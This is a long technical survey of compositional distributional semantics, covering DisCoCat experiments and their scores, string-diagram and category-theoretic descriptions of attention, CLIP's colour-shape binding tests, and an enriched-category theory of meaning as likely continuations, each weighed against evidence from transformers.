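Most experiments use one kind of task, which *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) illustrates with "woman files application". The experimenter replaces "files" with "registers" and then with "smooths", and checks whether the model places the original sentence closer to the "registers" version than to the "smooths" version. People rate the same pairs for similarity. The score is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the pairs in the same order as the raters and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

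Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011), in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, built a matrix for each verb from the British National Corpus. For each occurrence of the verb, they multiplied every entry of the subject's vector by every entry of the object's vector, then added up the resulting matrices. Suppose "show" occurs only in "table show result" and "map show location". "Table" and "result" have weights of 6.6 and 7 on the context word "far", and "map" and "location" have weights of 5.6 and 5.9. The ("far", "far") entry of the matrix for "show" is then 6.6 × 7 + 5.6 × 5.9 = 79.24. To compose a sentence, they formed the same kind of matrix from its subject and object and multiplied it entry by entry with the verb's matrix. The result has large entries where the sentence's subject and object resemble the verb's usual ones.

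They used an existing set of sentences with intransitive verbs and a new set of 200 transitive pairs, which 25 people rated:

| Method | Intransitive | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| Verb alone, ignoring context | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Addition | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Entry-by-entry multiplication | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| DisCoCat | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.40 | 0.62 |

DisCoCat came first on transitive sentences, but only 0.05 ahead of ignoring the subject and object altogether.

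A companion paper by the same researchers, *Experimenting with Transitive Verbs in a DisCoCat* (2011), compared three ways of building the verb's matrix. The Kronecker method, one of the three, multiplies the verb's vector by itself and uses no information about the verb's subjects and objects. It scored 0.28, higher than the matrices built from subjects and objects. With this method, the similarity of two sentences is the product of two cosines, one for the verbs combined with the subject and one for the verbs combined with the object. Swapping the subject and object in both sentences leaves that product unchanged. A method can therefore score well on this task without representing who did what to whom.

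Milajevs, Kartsaklis and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Neural Word Representations in Tensor-Based Compositional Settings*, repeated the verb test with vectors from word2vec, a small neural network that learns to predict neighbouring words. They added a second task, in which people rate the similarity of whole transitive sentences. The table shows the results for word2vec and for the better of two count-based sets of vectors on the second task:

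| Method | Verb task, counts | Verb task, word2vec | Sentence task, counts | Sentence task, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb alone | 0.325 | 0.107 | 0.602 | 0.561 |
| Addition | 0.275 | 0.149 | 0.732 | 0.689 |
| Matrix from subjects and objects | 0.341 | 0.362 | 0.437 | 0.618 |
| Copy-object | 0.331 | 0.456 | 0.306 | 0.655 |

Copy-object applies the verb's matrix to the object and multiplies the result entry by entry with the subject. It clearly performed best on the verb task, but no tensor method beat addition on whole sentences. The design of the tasks probably explains much of this difference. In the verb task, both sentences contain the same subject and object, so adding those vectors makes every pair look alike. When the sentences have different words, topic overlap accounts for much of people's ratings, and addition captures topic well.

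Meyer and Lewis brought in BERT. Their best model learns several sense vectors for each word and combines them into a 17-by-17 density matrix. The table gives the results for one version of it, with five senses per word and Phaser as the composition rule:

| Sentences | Density matrices | BERT | Best static-vector method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb | 0.328 | 0.140 | 0.397 |
| Subject, verb and object | 0.365 | 0.266 | 0.304 |
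| With adjectives, 2012 set | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.413 |
| With adjectives, 2013 set | 0.309 | 0.314 | 0.285 |

They report beating every baseline on three of the four sets, but only by choosing a different version for the 2013 set, where that version scored 0.345. On the second and third sets, the best static method used the verb's vector alone, with no composition.

The comparison is also unfair to BERT. Meyer and Lewis used the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of each input. BERT's training used that vector to judge whether one passage follows another, which has little to do with the sense of a verb. A better test would compare the activation of "files" with the activation of "registers" in the same sentence, because simple classifiers find a word's sense in its own activation. The results support density matrices as an improvement on static vectors, but don't establish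 how density matrices compare with a transformer.

### Size, parsing and the choice of sentence space

The tensors grow quickly with the number of arguments a word takes. If nouns and sentences both have 300 dimensions, an adjective needs 90,000 numbers, a transitive verb 27 million, and a verb with two objects, like "give", 8.1 billion. "Angry dogs chase furry cats", an example from *Multi-Step Regression Learning for Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2013), requires two vectors, two matrices and a third-order tensor. *Collaborative Training of Tensors for Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2016) points out that many words also occur with several types and need a separate tensor for each. Density matrices double the order of each tensor, so a transitive verb needs 24 million numbers even in 17 dimensions.

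The usual response is to store less. Grefenstette (2013), in *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics*, shows that under certain assumptions a smaller array gives exactly the same results as the full tensor. Storing less makes the model less expressive, however. The 2011 matrices can strengthen or weaken combinations of features that the subject and object already have, but any combination that is zero in the arguments stays zero in the sentence. Phaser is even less expressive, because it represents a verb in the same way as a noun.

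*Learning Type-Driven Tensor-Based Meaning Representations* (Polajnar, Fågåraşan and Clark, 2013) instead keeps the third-order tensor and shrinks the sentence space to two dimensions, which express how plausible the sentence is. With 300-dimensional nouns, each verb would take 180,000 numbers.

These models differ in what a sentence vector contains. In a space of truth values, all true sentences have the same meaning. Bradley and colleagues use a single axis for surprise, on which "Rosie wears boots" is unsurprising and "Rosie wears a boot" is surprising. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh used N for intransitive sentences and N ⊗ N for transitive ones, so their vectors for "dogs run" and "dogs chase cats" have different numbers of dimensions and can't be compared by cosine. This loses one of the main attractions of the original proposal, which was that sentences of any structure could be compared.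 Copy-object restores this ability by putting every sentence in N, but it then describes sentences with the features of nouns.

DisCoCat also needs to know the grammar of each sentence. Yeung and Kartsaklis (2021), in *A CCG-Based Version of the DisCoCat Framework*, observe that eleven years after the original paper, all experiments still used small datasets of simple, fixed sentence types, because nobody had a robust pregroup parser. They instead parse sentences with combinatory categorial grammar, for which good parsers exist, and translate the result. They converted every sentence of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* this way. Each converted sentence still needs a tensor for every word, and contracting those tensors can take a lot of computation. De Felice (2022), in *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing*, proves that evaluating such models is tractable for structures from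 dependency grammar, which links each word to the word it depends on, but #P-complete in general, which makes an efficient general algorithm very unlikely.

The last objection is that simple addition often did as well. Supporters can answer that the tests barely measure the use of grammar, and Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh themselves asked for experiments that measure sensitivity to syntax directly. That is reasonable, but then their gain of 0.05 is not much evidence for the grammatical part of the model.

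### What the model would imply for a transformer

Requiring meanings to be composed by a functor from grammar rules out very little. De Felice describes logical models, tensor models and some neural networks as functors of this kind. DisCoCat's testable claim about transformers is that verbs act as multilinear maps, which are linear in each argument when the others are held fixed. For a given subject and verb, doubling the object's vector should therefore double the result, and an object vector halfway between two others should give a result halfway between theirs.

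Current models cannot implement this literally, with a separate tensor for each verb. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, and its activations have 4,096 numbers. A single unrestricted transitive-verb tensor at that width would have 4,096³ entries, or about 69 billion. At most, the model could have one shared mechanism that derives each verb's effect from the verb's vector.

Attention provides some of what multilinear composition needs. It multiplies a score, itself a product of two tokens' vectors, by a third vector, so tokens can affect each other multiplicatively. But the softmax and the feedforward layers are not linear, so a transformer could only be approximately multilinear. It also receives no parse, so it would have to learn which noun fills which slot.

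One could test the approximate version by taking many sentences of the form "The clerk files the …" and fitting a matrix that predicts the activation at the end of the sentence from the object's static vector. In a causal model, the activation must come from the object or a later token. One would then repeat this for other verbs and test the matrices on objects left out of the fitting. DisCoCat also predicts that each verb's own matrix should do better than a matrix borrowed from another verb, and better than one matrix shared by all verbs plus a fixed shift for each verb, which is all that an additive account allows.

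None of the experiments above tests this. They compare finished sentence vectors with human ratings, and the only transformer they include is BERT. The closest evidence comes from another model by Meyer and Lewis, who collected BERT's activations for each word across a corpus, reduced them to 17 dimensions and combined them into a density matrix. The entropy of these matrices correlated at 0.42 to 0.46 with the number of senses listed in the dictionary database WordNet, compared with 0.30 for their multi-sense model. So the spread of a word's activations does reflect its ambiguity, although frequency could account for some of the correlation, since frequent words tend to have both more senses and more varied contexts. The same matrices did badly at choosing between senses. With Phaser, all four versions had slightly negative correlations on the subject-verb-object sentences.

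Homonyms and polysemes behaved so similarly in the models Scott and colleagues measured that there is little evidence so far that transformers distinguish them as sharply as Piedeleu and colleagues do.

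## Category theory as a description of transformers

DisCoCat uses a functor to map a sentence's grammar to its meaning. Other researchers apply category theory to the neural network itself, regardless of the text it processes. They want one exact language for describing transformers, decision trees and grammar-driven models, so that they can compare these models part by part.

### Drawing a network

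A string diagram is a picture of a calculation. Wires stand for vector spaces, and boxes stand for functions between them. Joining the output of one box to the input of the next composes the two functions, and boxes drawn side by side work independently. A wire can also split, which copies a vector, or end, which discards it. String diagrams look like flowcharts but have exact rules. For example, sliding a box along its wire never changes the function the diagram represents, as long as the connections stay the same.

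One attention head looks like this, from input to output:

1. A wire carries the activations of all the tokens and splits into three copies.
2. Each copy enters a learned box of its own. The three boxes produce the queries, the keys and the values.
3. The query and key wires meet in a box that takes the dot product of every query with every key.
4. The scores pass through a box that scales them and applies the softmax.
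5. The resulting weights meet the values in a multiplication box, which produces a weighted sum for each token.
6. A last learned box turns the sums into vectors of the original size, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

Several such heads stand side by side in a full layer. Only four of the boxes in a head contain anything learned.

If a diagram has no path from an input to an output, the input cannot affect that output. For example, in a diagram of a causal model with a separate wire for each token, no path leads from "tired" back to "it". Such inferences are sometimes useful, but they depend only on the connections, not on what the network has learned.

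### When the parts of a diagram have meanings

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, separate the diagram of a model from the meaning of its parts. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) They work at the quantum computing company Quantinuum, and two of them, Bob Coecke and Stephen Clark, helped to invent DisCoCat. They define a compositional model as a combination of:

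- a signature, which lists the wires, the boxes and any equations between diagrams
- a structure category S, which contains every diagram one can build from the signature
- a semantics category C, such as functions between spaces of vectors
- a functor from S to C, which assigns a space to each wire and a function to each box.

For a transformer, the signature might include a box for the query map of a particular head, and the functor would supply the trained matrix. Two transformers with the same architecture but different weights have the same S and differ only in the functor.

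A model can also have an interpretation. An abstract interpretation names wires and boxes, and a concrete one also names particular values. In a model of why the ground is slippery, for example, an abstract interpretation might name one wire "sprinkler", and a concrete one might also name its values 0 and 1 "off" and "on". Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if every wire and box has at least an abstract interpretation. They deliberately leave open what counts as a "human-friendly" term.

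By this standard, their main examples compare as follows:

| Model | What the wires stand for | What the boxes stand for | Do single values have meanings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Words at the input and output, nothing fixed in between | Nothing fixed | Only at the input and output |
| Causal model | Named variables, such as rain | Mechanisms, such as rain wetting the ground | Often |
| DisCoCat | Grammatical types | Words | Usually not |
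| Conceptual-space model | Domains, such as colour | Concepts, such as yellow | Usually |

A causal model also lets its user calculate the effect of changing one mechanism while keeping the others the same. In the general version, which Tull and colleagues call "diagram surgery", the user replaces any part of a diagram and recalculates the output.

An abstract interpretation can be very easy to give, however. Before transformers, many language models were recurrent networks, which update a single vector after each word. If we draw such a network with one box per word, each box has an obvious name and the wire between them can be called "meaning so far", so every part has an abstract interpretation. The same network has hardly any abstract interpretations when drawn neuron by neuron. DisCoCat gets its abstract interpretations in much the same way. The box labelled "files" has a name, although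 its thousands or millions of entries may be unreadable. Concrete interpretations are harder to give, and DisCoCat usually lacks them too.

### Text circuits

DisCoCirc, a successor to DisCoCat, represents whole texts. Each person or thing in the text has a wire, and each word is a box that updates the wires it concerns. "Laughs" acts on one wire and "likes" on two. An adverb is a box with a hole that the verb's box fits into. In "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", the box for "hired" joins the wires of Alice and Bob, and the later box for "spoke to" joins those of Alice and Claire. No path leads from Claire to Bob's final state, so the model's information about Bob cannot depend on Claire.

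Tull and colleagues also describe "rewrite explanations" for such circuits. When the trained boxes satisfy an equation such as "if X is in Y, the answer to 'Where is X?' is Y", one can derive the model's answer by replacing parts of the diagram step by step. Researchers can look for such equations after training, or reward the model for satisfying them during training. The equations usually hold only approximately, but researchers can measure the error.

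Text circuits use the same boxes for texts of any length, so they suit tests of compositional generalisation, in which a model must handle new combinations of familiar parts. Reusing the boxes guarantees that the model produces an output for a longer text, but not that the output is correct. Tull and colleagues mention a trained quantum version of DisCoCirc, whose circuits are hard to simulate on ordinary computers.

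Text circuits are interpretable by design, but they are alternatives to transformers, so a text circuit's good score would not be evidence about how Llama handles the same text. They also assume that one of the hardest questions about context, what a pronoun refers to, has already been answered. Drawing the circuit for "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" requires putting "tired" on the chicken's wire, so one has to decide what "it" refers to before the circuit exists.

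### Theorems about attention

In *On the Anatomy of Attention*, Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), also at Quantinuum, use string diagrams to relate different kinds of attention. They treat each learned box as a universal approximator, a component that could become any function of the right type, so it can be replaced with any more specific arrangement of boxes. Their theorem, a coherence result, guarantees that such replacements are compatible with their shorthand for many identical boxes in parallel.

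With these rules they retrace how researchers got from standard attention to a faster kind called linear attention. It replaces the exponential in the softmax with a product φ(q)·φ(k), for some fixed function φ. Leaving out the step that makes the weights add up to 1, the calculation can then be grouped in two ways:

(φ(Q) φ(K)ᵀ) V = φ(Q) (φ(K)ᵀ V)

For 1,000 tokens and vectors of 64 numbers, the left side takes 128 million multiplications and the right side about 8 million. The right side is faster to compute, but both sides give identical activations.

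Khatri and colleagues also took four components from standard and linear attention, added one that merges two streams of data, and listed every way of combining up to five of them. After removing redundant designs, they had 14 attention mechanisms. They used each one to train small models of one to five layers on the Penn Treebank, a modest collection of English text. All 14 performed about equally well, and the gap between the best and the worst was smaller than the variation in a single design's performance during tuning.

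They suggest that popular accounts of transformers in terms of queries, keys and values may not explain why such models work, because any expressive way of exchanging information between tokens might be enough. That fits their results, but the models were tiny. They also used small networks to produce the queries, keys and values, where ordinary transformers use single matrices, and this extra flexibility may have masked differences between the designs. Above all, the experiment measured how well the models predict text, and two models can predict equally well while representing "bank" differently.

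Villani and McBurney (2024), in *The Topos of Transformer Networks*, aim to show what sets transformers apart from older networks. They split attention into two steps. "Choose" uses the tokens X to calculate the attention weights A(X), and "evaluate" applies those weights to the same tokens:

choose(X) is the function Z ↦ A(X) Z W, and Attention(X) = choose(X)(X)

In the toy example of "pond the bank", "choose" produces the weights 0.446, 0.108 and 0.446, and "evaluate" mixes the values in those proportions. Villani and McBurney then prove that a transformer is a morphism, or arrow, in a topos, which is a category rich enough to interpret higher-order logic. Older networks fit into a smaller category of piecewise-linear functions, from which the topos is built. They conclude that transformers are "higher-order reasoners".

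Villani and McBurney's theorem does not support that conclusion. In their own analysis, older networks also work in two steps. A layer with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, uses its input to select which units are active and then applies the matching linear function. Attention is more flexible because it can choose from a continuous range of functions instead of a finite set, but that doesn't obviously make its logic different in kind. Belonging to the topos does not set transformers apart either. The proof treats the input to "choose" as a bare set of points, and every function on a bare set belongs to the topos, including a table filled with random numbers. The theorem establishes that transformers belong to the topos, but not that they need to, and it yields no measurement of a trained model. Villani and McBurney also suggest building other layers whose weights depend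 on the input, which someone could test.

More recent work continues in both directions. *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) presents the query, key and value maps as a functor from vector spaces to vector spaces, so that composition carries over exactly. The construction requires these maps to be linear and does not cover the softmax, which makes the mixture depend on the surrounding words. It also applies to any choice of weights. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) belongs to a more practical line of research that turns diagrams into software for building and analysing networks. Such software can make code faster or safer without revealing anything about word meaning.

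### CLIP against grammar-driven models

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) directly compares grammar-driven composition with a trained transformer, using images. CLIP, a 2021 model, has an image encoder and a transformer text encoder, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The paper tests whether CLIP attaches the right colour to the right shape.

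The generated images showed cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. For each image, the model had to choose the correct caption from five, so guessing would score 20%. With one object, the wrong captions were other combinations of colour and shape. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong captions included the swapped pairs "red sphere" and "yellow cube". In the relational test, the wrong captions for "cube behind cylinder" included "cylinder behind cube". All the wrong captions described plausible scenes, whereas some earlier tests had used captions like "the grass eating a horse", which a model can reject without using the image.

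Lewis and colleagues then replaced CLIP's text encoder with several composition rules and trained the word representations to match CLIP's image vectors. The type-logical rule is the closest to DisCoCat, with matrices for adjectives and the copy-object method for relations. The role-filler rule binds each word to a vector for its grammatical role and adds the results. The table gives the percentage correct on combinations held out of this training:

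| Text side | One object | Two objects | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92.39 | 31.40 | 0.00 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 78.54 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Addition | 85.16 | 21.37 | 25.47 |
| Role-filler | 80.64 | 20.36 | 22.78 |
| Type-logical | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

CLIP's score of 31.40% is about what you would expect from a model that detects every colour and shape in the image but not which belong together. Such a model would rule out most of the random captions and guess among the correct one and the two swapped ones, scoring about a third. CLIP's mistakes fit this account, since only 1.51% of them had both the colour and the shape wrong. But unchanged CLIP was not trained on any of these images, so its scores on the other two sets are also relevant. They were 27.02% and 7.17%, so the result evidently depends on the colours and shapes involved.

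Addition cannot solve the two-object test even in principle. If a caption's score is the dot product of the image vector with the sum of its word vectors, then:

score(red cube) + score(yellow sphere) = score(red sphere) + score(yellow cube)

The two correct captions therefore can't both score higher than the swapped ones. Apart from small effects of scaling vectors to length 1, an additive model can answer at most half of these questions correctly, a limit that matrices were supposed to overcome.

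The type-logical model nevertheless did worst. It got 99.98% on the single-object combinations it had trained on and 0.92% on new ones. The likely reason is that training didn't fully determine its adjective matrices. "Red cube" was held out, so the model had applied the matrix for "red" only to the vectors for "sphere" and "cylinder", and a matrix's effect on two independent vectors doesn't determine its effect on a third. A model that composes by functor always produces a vector for "red cube", but nothing ensures that the vector is right. Three nouns are far too few to determine a matrix with hundreds of rows and columns, so the result for DisCoCat might be different in a test with a large vocabulary.

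The zero scores on the relational task are also less informative than they look, because the held-out set contained only two correct captions. A model that ignored the image and always preferred certain wordings could easily get both wrong every time.

Later studies also find this weakness and locate it more precisely. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that binding fails when CLIP compares an image with a text, but not within images or within texts. If so, the encoders represent which colour goes with which shape, and the failure is in matching image vectors with text vectors. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) concludes that it is not, and treats the problem as geometric because there are far more concepts than dimensions. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024), a linear model with no grammar predicted composite concepts such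 as "red sphere" from CLIP's scores for "red" and "sphere", with a mean average precision of up to 0.971, where 1 is perfect. This matches the single-object result.

Lewis and colleagues caution that they tested only CLIP. They cite a 2023 comparison by Clark and Jaini in which the image generator Imagen sometimes did better on a similar task. Two papers from 2026, *Formalizing the Binding Problem* and *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, also discuss binding in CLIP.

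### Can a diagram tell trained weights from random ones?

The central objection to categorical descriptions of transformers is that they omit what the model learned. Shuffling the numbers in a trained transformer's weight matrices changes neither its string diagram nor the theorems about attention, so the diagram doesn't contain what the model learned about a word such as "bank".

Tull and colleagues concede that anyone can draw any neural network as a huge string diagram, and that doing so does not make it interpretable. They argue that the diagram still shows which parts need an interpretation, and that where the stakes are high, people should build models whose parts have meanings from the start. This is a reasonable defence of text circuits and causal models. For existing transformers, however, the explanation still has to come from finding those interpretations, which researchers already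 do with probes and ablation.

Tull and colleagues doubt that such efforts will make much progress. They argue that there is no reason to expect networks to use human concepts, and that some training methods make a network less likely to store a concept in one place. Evidence from 2026, such as Cammarata's preliminary audits of single neurons, suggests this view is too pessimistic.

They also mention a weaker goal, causal abstraction, in which a trained network behaves approximately like a simpler model with interpreted parts. This makes diagrams testable. Suppose a simple diagram has a wire for the sense of "bank", leading from the earlier words to the prediction. Replacing what that wire carries should change the prediction to suit the other sense. Scott and colleagues did almost exactly this, without needing category theory, when they copied activations between sentences, and in the middle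 layers it usually worked.

A diagram makes a stronger claim if it also shows how several such wires connect. For example, it might have a path from the sense of "bank" to the referent of a later "it", but no path back. At a token whose activation carries both, changing the sense should then sometimes change the referent, but changing the referent should not change the sense. Two separate directions in activation space would not by themselves predict this asymmetry, but an ordinary causal graph would. A successful test would therefore be evidence for causal modelling in general, not for string diagrams in particular.

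## Meaning as the set of likely continuations

The probabilities a transformer gives to texts depend on its trained weights, whereas a string diagram does not. *An Enriched Category Theory of Language* (Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos, 2021) builds a category from those probabilities without modelling the network that produces them. It extends the idea behind distributional semantics from words to texts of any length and, unlike DisCoCat, needs no grammar as input.

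### Arrows with numbers on them

The objects of the category are texts. Each pair of texts x and y has a number π(y|x), the probability that y extends x, instead of a plain arrow from x to y. In an example from Bradley and colleagues, π(red firetruck | red) is 0.02, π(red idea | red) is 0.00001, and π(blue sky | red) is 0 because "blue sky" doesn't contain "red". Mathematicians call a category with values in place of arrows an enriched category.

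These values compose by multiplication. Suppose "red" occurs 1,000 times, 20 of them in "red firetruck", and 5 of those 20 in "red firetruck sped". The two steps have probabilities 0.02 and 0.25, and their product is 0.005, or 5 in 1,000. In general:

π(z|y) π(y|x) = π(z|x)

*The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models* (Bradley and Vigneaux, 2025) shows how to compute π from a causal language model. In this construction, y extends x only if it adds tokens on the right, and π(y|x) is the product of the model's next-token probabilities from the end of x to the end of y. If y lies on the way from x to z, the product for z splits at y into π(y|x) and π(z|y), so the rule π(z|y)π(y|x) = π(z|x) holds. Otherwise the rule can fail. If x is "green", y is "green lantern" and z is "green salad", the left side is 0 and the right side isn't. But an enriched category only requires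 that the left side never exceed the right, so the construction still works.

Here is a toy model with five texts. After "The bank", the next word is "lent" (probability 0.75) or "eroded" (0.25). After "The bank lent", the next word is "money" (0.8) or "nothing" (0.2). The text ends after "eroded", "money" or "nothing".

| Text | π from "The bank" | Distance, −ln π | π from "The bank lent" | π from "The bank eroded" |
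|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bank lent | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| The bank lent money | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The bank lent nothing | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| The bank eroded | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 1 |

The logarithm turns products into sums, so distances add up along a text. The distance from "The bank" to "The bank lent" is 0.29, and from there to "The bank lent money" is 0.22, which gives a total of 0.51. The distance in the other direction is infinite, because going back has probability 0. The values from "The bank" to all five texts add up to 2.75, so they aren't a probability distribution. The values for the three finished texts add up to 1, and Bradley and Vigneaux prove that this holds for every causal model.

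### A text's profile

The Yoneda lemma, a basic result of category theory, implies that an object's relations to all other objects determine it up to isomorphism. Bradley and colleagues therefore define the meaning of a text x as its profile, the function that sends every text c to π(c|x). This function is called a representable copresheaf, and it is not a sheaf because it has no gluing condition. In the toy model, the profile of "The bank" covers both loans and erosion, and adding one more word removes one or the other.

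The value from a profile f to a profile g is the smallest ratio g(c)/f(c) over all texts c, capped at 1. From the profile of "The bank lent" to that of "The bank", the ratios are 0.75/1, 0.60/0.80 and 0.15/0.20, which all equal 0.75. The value from "The bank" to "The bank lent" in the original category is also 0.75. The enriched Yoneda lemma guarantees this match, with the direction reversed, for every pair of texts.

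This match makes the comparison useless for synonyms. No text begins with both "The bank lent" and "The bank loaned", so comparing their profiles gives 0, the same as for "lent" and "eroded". Bradley and colleagues' original version counts texts that contain the expression anywhere, but then "lent" and "loaned" share only the texts that contain both words. They are synonyms because one can replace the other, so a useful measure of similarity has to remove the two expressions and compare only the text around them.

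### And, or and implication

A function f counts as a profile if π(d|c) f(c) never exceeds f(d). Some functions that meet this condition aren't the profile of any text, so profiles can also represent combined meanings. "And" takes the smaller of two profiles' values at each text, and "or" takes the larger. Bradley and colleagues suggest that combining "he" and "she" with "or" would give the concept of a gender-neutral pronoun. Combining "red" and "blue" with "and" gives a profile that is positive only on texts containing both words. If extensions only add tokens on the right, combining the profiles of two texts with "and" gives 0 everywhere unless one text begins with the other.

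Implication depends on a context. In a simple yes-or-no version, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". In the context of "ruby" it does not. The graded version of "x implies y" in context c is the smallest value, over all texts d, of

π(d|y) / min(π(d|c), π(d|x))

again with an upper limit of 1. This is hard to use with a real model. A single text with "French flag" and "red" but no "blue" brings the value down to 0, and such a text always exists, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability. The formula can also give a low value to an implication that is certain. Every text that begins with "The bank lent" also begins with "The bank", yet in the context of "The bank lent" the toy model gives this implication only 0.75.

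### Magnitude

Magnitude is a number that measures the effective size of an enriched category, much as counting measures the size of a set. Bradley and Vigneaux calculate it for a causal model whose outputs have a maximum length. They multiply all distances by a number t, which amounts to raising every π to the power t, and obtain:

Mag(t) = (t − 1) Σₓ Hₜ(pₓ) + N

N is the number of possible outputs. The sum covers every unfinished text x, and pₓ is the model's next-token distribution after x. Hₜ(p) is the Tsallis entropy, (1 − Σᵢ pᵢᵗ)/(t − 1). It is 0 when one token is certain and approaches the Shannon entropy as t approaches 1.

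Starting from "The bank", the toy model has two unfinished texts and three outputs. At t = 2, the entropies of the unfinished texts are 0.375 and 0.32, so the magnitude is 3 + 0.375 + 0.32 = 3.695. The magnitude would be 3 if each unfinished text always had the same next word, and 4 if its possible next words were equally likely. The slope of the magnitude at t = 1 is the sum of the Shannon entropies, 0.56 + 0.50 = 1.06.

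Since the calculation can start from any prompt, magnitude could measure how many continuations a prompt leaves open, or how much fine-tuning narrows a model's range. Bradley and Vigneaux report no experiments. One obstacle is that the sum gives every unfinished text equal weight, and nearly all possible token sequences are gibberish that the model would hardly ever produce. Weighting each entropy by the probability of reaching that text gives 0.56 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.94, which is the Shannon entropy of the finished outputs. Researchers can estimate that by sampling, without any category theory. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) similarly measures the size of a model's "generation space" from the entropy of each next step.

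Neither quantity measures ambiguity. "My favourite food is" leaves many continuations open, although none of its words is ambiguous. To find out what a prompt leaves undecided, we have to look at what the continuations are about. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a request for a love story about a nurse. By default the model wrote about a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Openings with a female nurse changed little, while those with a male nurse led to more same-sex relationships.

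### Comparing sentences by their continuations

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, tested whether continuations capture what people mean by similar meaning. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample 20 continuations of each of two sentences, up to 20 tokens long.
2. Score all 40 continuations after each sentence. The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long continuations from scoring low merely because they are long.
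3. Average the absolute difference between the logarithms of the two scores.

The second step has to depart from the theory to account for synonyms. It scores the same continuation after both sentences, so two paraphrases can have nearly the same profile.

People had rated the similarity of the sentence pairs in seven test sets. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with their ratings:

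| Method | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | GPT-2 | 0.493 |
| Continuations | Falcon-7B | 0.657 |
| Continuations | LLaMA-33B | 0.666 |
| Probability of one sentence after the other | Falcon-7B | 0.475 |
| Next-token distribution after the sentence | Falcon-7B | 0.224 |
| Average of encoder activations | ST5, 11B | 0.580 |
| Training on sentence similarity | SimCSE-BERT | 0.763 |

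Continuations of 20 tokens evidently capture much more of a sentence's meaning than the next token alone. Liu and colleagues point out that "The" is a likely next token after almost any sentence.

However, the Falcon baselines all use the model's outputs, so they don't show whether its activations would have done as well. The nearest test is an existing method called PromptEOL, which prompts the model to sum up the sentence in one word and uses the resulting token representation. On LLaMA-13B it scored 0.656, against 0.653 for continuations, and it needs only one pass through the model. When Liu and colleagues also gave the continuation method a prompt, adding "This sentence implies" after each sentence, its score on LLaMA-13B rose to 0.778.

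That large gain suggests the raw distribution of continuations reflects much more than meaning. For example, LLaMA-13B's score falls from 0.653 to 0.589 when the sentences don't all end with a full stop, because a model continues an unfinished sentence differently from a finished one. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with LLaVA, a model that accepts images. It tends to describe an image but continues a caption unpredictably, so an image and its caption can have quite different profiles. LLaVA's continuations matched people's ratings of image pairs better than CLIP did (0.815 against CLIP's best of 0.721), but did worse on images paired with captions (0.571 against 0.646) until a prompt made the continuations more alike.

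Liu and colleagues also used the "and" operation to test which of two sentences entails the other. They took the smaller of the two sentences' scores for each continuation, then checked which sentence's profile was closer to the result. Using LLaMA-13B, they identified the direction of entailment correctly in 63.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. On 166 pairs of words such as "puppy" and "dog", the models were 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points better than chance at identifying the more general word.

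The theory alone does not determine which profile should contain the other. For words, Liu and colleagues expect the more specific word to have the smaller profile, since "animal" can usually replace "dog". For sentences, they expect the reverse. "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking", so whatever follows from the second sentence also follows from the first, and the more specific sentence should allow more continuations. This expectation about sentences depends on an assumption about what people tend to write next. They compared the test only with likelihoods and guessing. Sentence length would also have been a useful control, because the more specific sentence is often longer.

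The method takes a lot of compute because each new pair of sentences needs its own continuations. When Liu and colleagues scored every sentence on the same 20 continuations, the correlation on one validation set fell from 0.747 to 0.494. A small fixed list of continuations is therefore a poor substitute for an activation vector.

### Same outputs, different internals

This theory uses only a model's output probabilities. Reordering the neurons in a feedforward layer, along with their weights, changes neither the outputs nor the category. An impossibly large lookup table with the same probabilities would also have the same category as the transformer. So could two models that settle the sense of "bank" in different layers, one in its fifth and the other in its fifteenth. The theory therefore can't predict that the distance between senses peaks in the middle layers, or explain why it does.

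Bradley and colleagues speculate about one possible link to the internals. In terms of distances, "or" takes a minimum, and weighting a profile adds a constant to it. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2024), in *Directed Metric Structures arising in Large Language Models*, describe the whole space of profiles as generated by these two operations from the profiles of single texts. Networks with ReLU units compute functions built from closely related operations, but this is true of any such network, trained or not.

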